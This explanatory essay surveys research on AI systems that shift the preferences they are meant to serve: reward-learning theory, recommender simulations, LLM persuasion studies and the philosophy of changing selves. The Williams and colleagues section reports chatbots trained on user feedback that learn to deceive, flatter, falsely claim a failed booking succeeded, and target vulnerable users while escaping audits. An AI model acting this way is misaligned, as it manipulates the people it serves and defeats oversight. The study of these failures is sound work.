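Influencing Bob earns 110 fewer points than leaving him alone in the first step and 90 more in each later step. Even a much smaller gain would eventually make up for the initial loss. If each later step earned only 11 points, 1 more than leaving him alone would, influence would produce a higher total once the horizon reached 112 steps.

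Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two possible values of θ, no randomness, and a change that the AI cannot reverse. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change. Bob can recover, so the theorem does not strictly cover his case, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem is about policies that are optimal under this objective, and a real system might not have the ability or the data to find one.

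A short planning horizon prevents some influence on preferences. A system that plans only three steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps, and it will reject a quicker one whose reward arrives only after ten. Some researchers have therefore recommended myopic systems, which consider only the immediate reward.

Another of the paper's examples, clickbait, shows why that is not enough. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 8 and news 5, while a disillusioned user gives any story 1. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because that gets at least 5 + 5 = 10, while starting with clickbait gets 8 + 1 = 9. If it makes a new plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait. If it knows that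 the interaction will end at a fixed time, it shows clickbait on the last step, because the lost trust can't affect any later steps.

The user in this example has mainly changed their belief about how good the recommendations are. The myopic system still influences θ because it does not account for the consequences of its actions. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to get users addicted, which takes more steps than showing them a misleading headline.

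Influencing a person can also be optimal only for a middle range of horizons. In a case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence gives the higher total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer would need to know how people respond to each kind of influence before choosing a safe horizon, and a horizon that is safe for one kind may not be safe for another.

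### Learning a reward function and steering what one learns

The recommender in these examples receives clicks as its reward. An AI that instead tries to learn the right reward function while it acts can gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The child stands for the AI. Because banking is easier, success as a banker is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, while success as a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's.

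A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function after a complete history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment. In symbols, for a reward function R, a history h and possible environments μ,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The first factor is a fixed link between the environment and the reward, and the AI's actions can only affect how much it finds out about μ.

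A process is unriggable if the AI cannot steer it, on average, towards a particular reward function. More exactly, the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities, must have the same expected value whatever the AI does. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would answer:

| What the child knows in advance | What asking does | Type of process |
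|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable and unriggable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Each parent says "banker" half the time, but they may disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks a career by picking a parent | Riggable and influenceable |

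If separate coin tosses determine the parents' answers, the child cannot expect to do better by asking one parent than the other. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines which career is right, because the answer depends on whom the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If an AI is only learning facts, it cannot expect any way of gathering evidence to favour one conclusion. But an unriggable process can be influenceable, as another example from the paper shows. A coin toss decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, white and black have an equal chance of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The program will still reverse the reward,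 because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour, though constructing it usually requires a larger set of possible environments. The counterpart can be artificial. In the case with two coin tosses, when both parents would say "banker", the "fact" the child learns is a reward equal to one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent proposed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an unriggable process learns what the designer had in mind.

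Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. Asking her is worse by both standards, but the child still does it, because her answer selects the banker reward function, and 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available to a doctor.

An AI may also avoid learning. In a small simulated world, an agent could walk to some money, a stethoscope or either parent, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. It gave each of two careers a probability of one half until it asked a parent. When it could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", it never asked. It walked straight to the money, which was worth 10 under the other career's reward function, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function,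 which its parents would have confirmed, it received −0.1.

In the cooperative game, θ is fixed, so a robot that learns it is learning a fact. But if an AI aims at whatever Bob will want at the end of their interaction, and its actions affect what he will want, then no prior fact about the world determines the reward function, and the learning process is influenceable. Better measurement does not fix this, because the AI could know Bob's θ perfectly at every step and still have shaped it. If the AI can expect to move Bob towards a θ that is easier to satisfy, the process is also riggable.

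Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward counterfactually. An AI told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write it itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to maximise the reward they would have written had nobody switched it on. For a person whose θ can change, the corresponding objective is to satisfy the preferences they would have had without the AI, which is one of several objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. That counterfactual is hard to specify properly. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand.

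### Systems trained on simulated users

An incentive to influence preferences matters in practice only if training leads a system to act on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users so that they knew everyone's true preferences.

Each simulated user's preference was a direction, like a compass bearing, and users liked items that pointed the same way. They chose from a list by a version of the Boltzmann rule. The lists also shaped users' beliefs about what the recommender would show in future, and their preferences gradually shifted towards ones that those items would satisfy. All users' preferences started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement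 by moving preferences there.

They then trained a myopic recommender and one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a version of each with a modified objective that rewarded recommendations suited to users' initial preferences and to the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

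| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, modified objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, modified objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by concentrating users' preferences in one region, but the content it showed them had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. With the modified objective, the long-term recommender served users' initial preferences much better, but its engagement fell by about 30%.

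Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it does. Their method for predicting these shifts before deployment learns from users' past choices, without access to the preferences themselves. It ranked the long-term recommenders in the right order in this setting, but it requires the designer to assume an observation model.

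Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that was already safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used four settings, which differ in what, if anything, the chatbot changes in the user.

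| Setting | What earns good feedback | What the chatbot learned to do | What it changes in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish | No new wish is needed, since the user already has it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | Claim that the booking worked, or raise doubts about the trip | A belief about the booking, or the wish to travel |
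| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks | Beliefs about the risks, and through them the decision |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views | No new opinion is needed |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Much of it was flattery or deception, neither of which requires the user's preferences to change. The booking assistant came closest to showing the incentive in the Dynamic Reward MDP. After failing to book a flight, it might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user then no longer wants the trip, they have no reason to complain about the failed booking.

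Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. Background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups, encouraging harmful wishes in the vulnerable users and giving everyone else appropriate advice. An audit of typical conversations would probably miss this. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

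Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data to the training and using other language models to filter out problematic conversations. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by leading the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, though they did not test this. Their experiments are good evidence about what a chatbot learns from such feedback, but do not establish how many real users give such feedback or whether these tactics would work on them.

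### Evidence from real users

Conversations with AI systems can change what people believe, for better or worse. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot that argued for the theory raised belief about as much as one that argued against it lowered belief.

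People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more favourably. This resembles Bob's case, in which harmful influence leads to better feedback, except that here the researchers told the chatbot which side to take and it did not learn the strategy through training. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, as we would expect if the chatbot had changed people's beliefs without giving them a lasting taste for conspiracy theories.

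Political attitudes are harder to classify, because someone's support for a tax depends partly on what they think it would do and partly on how much they care about the results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and measured how far a conversation moved their agreement with political statements. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims but were less accurate. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

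In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Choosing a candidate is closer to a preference than agreeing with a factual claim is, but the chatbots were much less persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence. Both studies suggest that AI persuasion works largely through beliefs. An AI that learns from the resulting choices would infer a different θ whether the persuasion had changed people's beliefs or their preferences.

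The clearest experiment on wanting tested chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to different versions, so differences between the groups cannot come from lonelier people picking a friendlier chatbot. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Over a month of use, people showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

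This is closer to a changed preference than anything in the persuasion studies, though beliefs changed too. People who used the relationship-seeking versions saw the chatbot more as a friend than a tool, and a month of exposure shifted their views on whether AI systems are conscious. Someone might miss a chatbot because they have become attached to it, or because they now think it has feelings. The experiment does not fully separate these explanations.

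In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects outside the laboratory by using a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. In about one in 2,100, they found severe potential for distorting value judgements, as when a user lets the AI decide whether their partner is in the wrong. These figures measure the risk of distortion, not confirmed cases, because a conversation rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards.

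Users rated conversations with more of this potential higher than average. When users showed signs of having acted on the AI's value judgements or instructions, some expressed regret, and ratings fell below average. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. If these patterns are general, a system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid some advice that people later regret, but it would get no negative feedback about false beliefs that people never discover.

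Researchers can study how ranking algorithms influence people over weeks or months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to resemble YouTube.

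Other field experiments have found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content appeared in the feeds of about 1,250 X users over ten days. Seeing less of it made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect. These feelings are part of how someone evaluates things, so this is more than a change in factual belief. But the researchers chose what to promote, and the effect was small.

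*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the conflicting results. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on current events, such as the war in Ukraine, but not in their party identity. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

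An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Guess and colleagues' did, could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had influenced people earlier. Measuring the natural reward evolution by having an AI do nothing from today has the same problem, because users would start with a θ, and a list of accounts they follow, that the algorithm had already helped to shape.

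## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences to serve

A designer who knew exactly how an AI system would change someone's preferences would still have to decide which of those preferences the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must then either override what she wants now or abandon a precaution she took against such requests.

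How an AI should respond to a changed preference depends partly on why the preference changed. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, their average or neither. Averaging makes sense if the changes are noise around a fixed value. But suppose someone used to favour giving a kidney to the patient who had waited longest and, after reflection, now favours the patient who would gain the most years of life. A system that gave both criteria equal weight would follow a policy that this person has never held.

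### Making θ part of the state

One proposal would avoid this choice by treating the person's θ as part of the state of the world. The reward in an MDP can depend on anything in the state, so a single fixed reward function would then cover every step, and a change of preference would count as a change in the state.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the designer still has to specify that function's values. Suppose an AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, and he goes from hating such material to loving it. Showing it scores −100 under his θ before the step and +100 under his θ after. The enlarged state contains both θs, but the reward function has to return one number. The obvious choice is −100, the score under the θ Bob has when the step begins. If the designer applies that rule at every step, the total is real-time reward, which gives the AI an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.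 The designer has then adopted a controversial objective without arguing for it. If the designer instead leaves the function unspecified until someone decides which θ's score counts, enlarging the state has not helped to make that decision.

Maximizing real-time reward can also go against a person's wishes when those wishes are the same under all their θs. Carroll and colleagues constructed an example in which a person has two possible θs, which we can think of as an ordinary mood and an elated one. The AI can leave the person alone, which brings back the ordinary mood, or manipulate them into elation. The person scores being left alone at 5 and manipulation at 0 in the ordinary mood, and at 25 and 20 when elated, so they prefer being left alone by 5 points in either mood. Yet over ten steps, starting in the ordinary mood, leaving them alone earns 50 points of real-time reward, while manipulating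 them for nine steps and leaving them alone on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Manipulation earns more only because the person scores both actions higher when elated.

A theorem in the same paper, Theorem 2, establishes what enlarging the state can achieve. For any Dynamic Reward MDP and any trajectory objective U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function in which exactly the same policies are optimal. The proof constructs it as follows:

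1. Each state in the new MDP contains the whole history so far, including every earlier state of the world, θ and action.
2. The transition rule adds the latest events to that history.
3. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U(ξ) for the completed history.

Every history has the same total reward in both models, so the same policies have the highest expected total. For example, if the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of three steps, the total given at the end is 100 under real-time reward, −300 if all three steps are scored using his original θ, and +300 if they are scored using his final θ. If the AI leaves him alone, the total is 30 under all three rules. Each rule gives an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, and the AI should leave Bob alone only in the one that uses his original θ.

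The theorem gives defenders of fixed rewards a formal argument. Anyone who can write down U can keep using the theory and algorithms developed for fixed rewards, even when preferences change. The construction can take a lot of computation, since two actions over ten steps already give 1,024 possible action sequences. Some objectives don't require the full history, though, and for real-time reward the current θ is enough.

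However, the function U that the theorem supplies differs in kind from the fixed hidden reward. In the original model, θ was a fact about the person that caused their answers, so the answers were evidence about it. Bob's answers come from whichever θ he has when someone asks, while U is a rule the designer has chosen for combining his θs. Asking Bob to choose the rule may not help, because he might favour one that protects his present preferences, whatever they are. The best hope for defending the original model is that some people have a stable view about which rule to use, even as their other preferences change. For example, a woman might believe all her life that others should respect whatever she wants at the time. For her, U could be a hidden quantity that an AI infers. But few people have had a reason to think about which rule they would want, and people most often construct answers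 on the spot when a question is unfamiliar.

### Eight candidate objectives

Bob's case forces a designer to choose because it is normatively ambiguous, which means that no policy is best by every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if Bob has some chance of having it under some policy. Some changes of preference don't force a choice. For example, if a listener's liking for jazz grows from mild to strong, and playing jazz is the best policy by both the earlier and the later θ, the case is unambiguous.

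The definition includes θs that the person could have but never does. Making an AI more capable can therefore make a case ambiguous even if the AI does nothing, because the AI could now turn the person into someone who would disagree with their present self.

In ambiguous cases the designer needs a rule, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight. In the table, r_t(θ) is the reward that θ gives to what happens at step t. The person starts with θ_0, has θ_t at step t and ends with θ_H.

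| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | The person living through each moment should judge it | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every objection the person had before the AI changed them |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ_0) | An AI gains nothing from new preferences if they don't count | Can lock in old preferences, or satisfy them in ways that make the person miserable |
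| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ if the AI does nothing) × r_t(θ) | People would have changed anyway, so their preferences without the AI should count | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Rules out influence, then serves current preferences | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
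| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the present step only | An AI that ignores the future cannot plan to change people | Still allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less useful |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No sum. Every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | The AI should make things better by every standard the person could have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

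Final reward gives an AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone after just one step, because Bob the conspiracy theorist rates that step at +100, while the original Bob would have rated being left alone at only +10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models, in which people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, their judgment reflects that.

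Maximising initial reward has the opposite problem, because it can lead an AI to keep a person's preferences from changing. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The best policy under those preferences is to encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot play a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whichever task they do. The person at first enjoys only delivering plates. A robot that maximises initial reward may physically block them from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise the team's score, because they might start to enjoy it and deliver fewer plates. Relearning the person's preferences every so often may not help, since someone the AI has kept from changing will keep reporting the same preferences.

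Natural shifts reward avoids this by letting the standard change as it would have without the AI. But people do not always change for the better on their own. If loneliness would have made someone bitter, the AI has to give weight to the judgments of the bitter person they would have become, even if its company prevents the change.

A designer may also find it hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it chose each by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, including any later videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session. Real recommenders do not fully meet these conditions.

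ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, sometimes allows the AI to do more than nothing. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad to have chosen whichever career they ended up in, so no policy is best under all the preferences Taylor might have. But Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst result under any of those preferences, including the current undecided ones, so the AI may encourage either career. ParetoUD gives it no basis for choosing between them, although the choice would determine which preferences Taylor ends up with.

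### The reluctant poet

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

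Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step he spends as a poet at +10, while the Derek who has become a poet scores it at −10, and both score any other step at 0. Encouragement in one step makes him a poet in the next, and without it he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns. If the assistant encourages him constantly for ten steps, he is a poet for the last nine. Under his initial θ, this scores +90, compared with 0 if the assistant leaves him alone, but his real-time reward is −90. The best policy by his initial preferences therefore makes him a poet and keeps him one, although it replaces those preferences with an aversion to poetry.

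Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and never tested it. Under final reward, the best policy is for the assistant to encourage him for nine steps and stop at the tenth, because his ambition then returns and he approves in retrospect of the nine steps he spent miserable.

Someone who takes ambition seriously could reply that the assistant is right to encourage Derek. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people admire artists who made that choice. But under initial reward, the assistant would keep encouraging him however unhappy he became and however clearly he asked to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that the later Derek's scores could be arbitrarily low without affecting the initial total.

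### The same mathematics and the opposite verdict

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula, whether one of these eight or a better one, can be guaranteed to find the right answer, because two cases can have the same mathematical structure but call for different treatment.

The second case is Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which keeps her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When she is energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. These are the same figures as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories, and her θ changes by the same rules. Yet many people would say that the trainer should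 nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone.

Over ten steps, starting from the original Bob, the tired Diana and the ambitious Derek, the objectives give these answers:

| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Nudge Diana? | Encourage Derek to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | No | No | Yes |
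| Natural shifts reward | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | No | A tie |
| Privileged reward | If θ* is the conspiracy theorist's | If θ* is the energetic Diana's | If θ* is the ambitious Derek's |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

The answers for Bob and Diana can differ only under privileged reward, and only if the designer picks θ* separately for each. This is easy for two known cases, but a social media feed affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and nobody can write a separate rule for every influence it might have.

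The argument assumes that the AI should act differently in the two cases, which is open to doubt. Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging a tired person who does not want it may be paternalistic. They call the nudge hard to judge and consider leaving Diana alone more or less acceptable. If the AI should leave both people alone, initial reward handles both cases correctly. However, the argument needs only one case in which influence is clearly right, and the same numbers would fit a small child who hates reading lessons and will later be glad of them.

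A better objection is that the cases look identical only because the model leaves out the facts that distinguish them. Bob changes because he comes to believe false claims, whereas Diana changes by getting off the sofa. They may also differ in their preferences about their own preferences. While tired, Diana may still wish she wanted to exercise, and Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to represent such wishes, because its reward functions score events in the world, not the change from one θ to another. If we added a term for that change, worth +150 to the tired Diana and −150 to the original Bob, the step that changes Diana would score +50 and the step that changes Bob would score −250, each judged by the person's preferences before the change. A formula could then treat the two cases differently.

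Another of the paper's examples shows how much that missing term can matter. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he intends. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This outcome is perfect under his original θ but scores −5 a day under his new one, because he misses his new target and worries about it. ParetoUD still permits the AI to make him anxious, because drinking two units scores higher than drinking one under every θ he could have, and no θ can score the change from calm to anxious.

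Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will not be able to collect everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. They think a system could quite plausibly learn nearly the same rewards for two cases that people judge in opposite ways. The argument is convincing for methods that learn from clicks and ratings, but it does not show that no model could tell Bob's case from Diana's.

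Adding preferences about preferences would also leave some conflicts unresolved. After his conversion, Bob may be delighted with the change and score it at +150. The designer then has to choose between the earlier and later Bob's opinions of the change, which is the original problem again. The extra term helps most when a person's earlier and later selves agree about the change, as a tired and an energetic Diana might.

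### How much weight earlier and later selves deserve

Philosophers discussed this choice long before anyone had to make it for an AI. In Parfit's own version of the poet example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man wanted when he was young to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to. He is now older and has lost all interest. It is hard to believe that his old desire gives him a reason to start writing poems. But most people think he should save for a retirement whose pleasures don't interest him yet. If his future desires count today, he needs to explain why his past ones don't.

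Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they will still feel like swimming by then, so an assistant should cancel the trip if they lose interest. Alice, however, meant her instruction about unhealthy food to hold even after she changed her mind. When a person expresses a desire, an assistant could ask which kind it is, since the question is easiest to answer then.

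The fact that a desire was unconditional does not settle whether to serve it over a later one. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and believe that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it on the young man's behalf.

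An AI that maximised initial reward would treat everyone as this wife treats her husband. The objection is that the older man has decades of experience that the younger one lacked, and he is the one who has to live without the land. If he changed his mind because he learned something, the promise prevents him from acting on what he learned.

A later self's approval is not a reliable guide either. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman observes that people often decide sensibly by asking what they will be glad to have done, as when someone stays in to work instead of going to the cinema. But a teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad it exists, and this does not show that having a baby so young was the better choice. The gladness comes from an attachment that the choice created, yet final reward would count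 that gladness in full. The problem arises even without deception or manipulation.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group who have to make a joint decision, and evaluates outcomes by a weighted average of their utilities. We can try a simple version on Bob. If the original θ gets weight w and the conspiracy theorist's θ gets 1 − w, ten steps of conspiracy theories score

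−1,000w + 1,000(1 − w) = 1,000 − 2,000w,

and ten steps of being left alone score

100w − 1,000(1 − w) = 1,100w − 1,000.

Leaving Bob alone is better only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the AI should turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

The result also depends on whether a point means the same to both Bobs. If the later Bob exaggerates and we divide his figures by ten, the threshold falls from 0.65 to about 0.15. It might help to compare both Bobs' figures against something they share, such as how much he enjoys his lunch, but someone would have to know that his enjoyment had stayed the same.

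The designer must also decide whether a possible self counts in histories where it never exists. If the conspiracy theorist's preferences count only in histories where Bob becomes one, leaving Bob alone scores 100, and the threshold is 0.45. People deciding about their own lives can perhaps settle such questions for themselves, and Pettigrew allows them to choose different weights. An AI company that set the weights would be settling these questions for its users.

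In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons in advance. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about most. So they cannot assign a value to the outcome and compare it with the alternative in the usual way. Paul suggests they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

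Critics answer that people can learn much from parents' reports and from statistics, and can treat the value of parenthood as uncertain, like the value of any gamble. Paul worries that someone who relied on such evidence would no longer be deciding from their own point of view. An AI already decides from outside that point of view, and it might predict new parents' satisfaction better than they could themselves. But that satisfaction is measured by the standards they would have as parents, so better prediction would not establish that the AI should steer someone into parenthood or away from it.

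The accounts so far treat earlier and later selves as separate parties with fixed opinions. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to change their own values. A student who finds symphonies dull may take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in them worth loving. She cannot yet fully grasp their value, so her present preferences do not fully explain her choice. In Callard's view, she can still act rationally, because she is guided by a value she is trying to acquire and knows that her grasp of it is inadequate.

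This gives an AI a reason to help Diana if she installed the trainer because she wanted to become someone who likes exercise, but it gives no reason to convert Bob. It also explains why it would be wrong to judge the student's first ten concerts only by how much she enjoyed them.

But aspirations can be mistaken, since people sometimes work hard to acquire values they would be better off without. An AI could also create an aspiration in a user and then help the user pursue it. And people welcome many changes they were not seeking. For example, someone might move to a city for work and come to love it. An AI that supported only changes its users were already seeking would have no basis for suggesting the move.

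### Forecasts of harm and standards of harm

A system might avoid the choice between selves by having no objective of its own. The Scientist AI, a predictor without goals that LawZero is building, partly does this. Bengio and colleagues require that its training never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers, so training does not push it towards making people easier to satisfy. But suppose it predicts that showing Bob conspiracy theories for ten days would give him a 90% chance of becoming a contented conspiracy theorist, compared with 2% otherwise. Even if both forecasts were correct, a recommender's designer would still not know whether to show him the material.

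The proposed guardrail turns such forecasts into decisions by withholding any answer that would raise the log-odds of a harmful event, H, by at least a set threshold. The forecasts about Bob lead to opposite decisions under two reasonable definitions of H:

- If H is "Bob comes to hold views that he would now reject", its probability rises from 2% to 90%, and its log-odds rise by about 6.1. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds the material.
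- If H is "Bob comes to regret what he was shown", its probability might be 1% either way, because contented conspiracy theorists rarely regret their conversion. The system then shows him the material.

These definitions disagree in the same way as initial and final reward. Bengio and colleagues say that people must choose H, but leave open how to choose it well. They say a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They expect a less robust definition to be enough, because H only determines what the guardrail blocks, and nothing in training pushes the predictor towards loopholes in H.

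The predictor can also assign probabilities to several readings of a vague description. If it gives each of the two definitions a probability of one half, the probability of harm to Bob rises from 1.5% to about 46%, and the guardrail blocks the material. This caution has much the same drawback as ParetoUD, since the guardrail would probably block Diana's nudge too. It also treats withholding an answer as the safe default. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. One such case would be a trainer that never speaks while its user's health declines.

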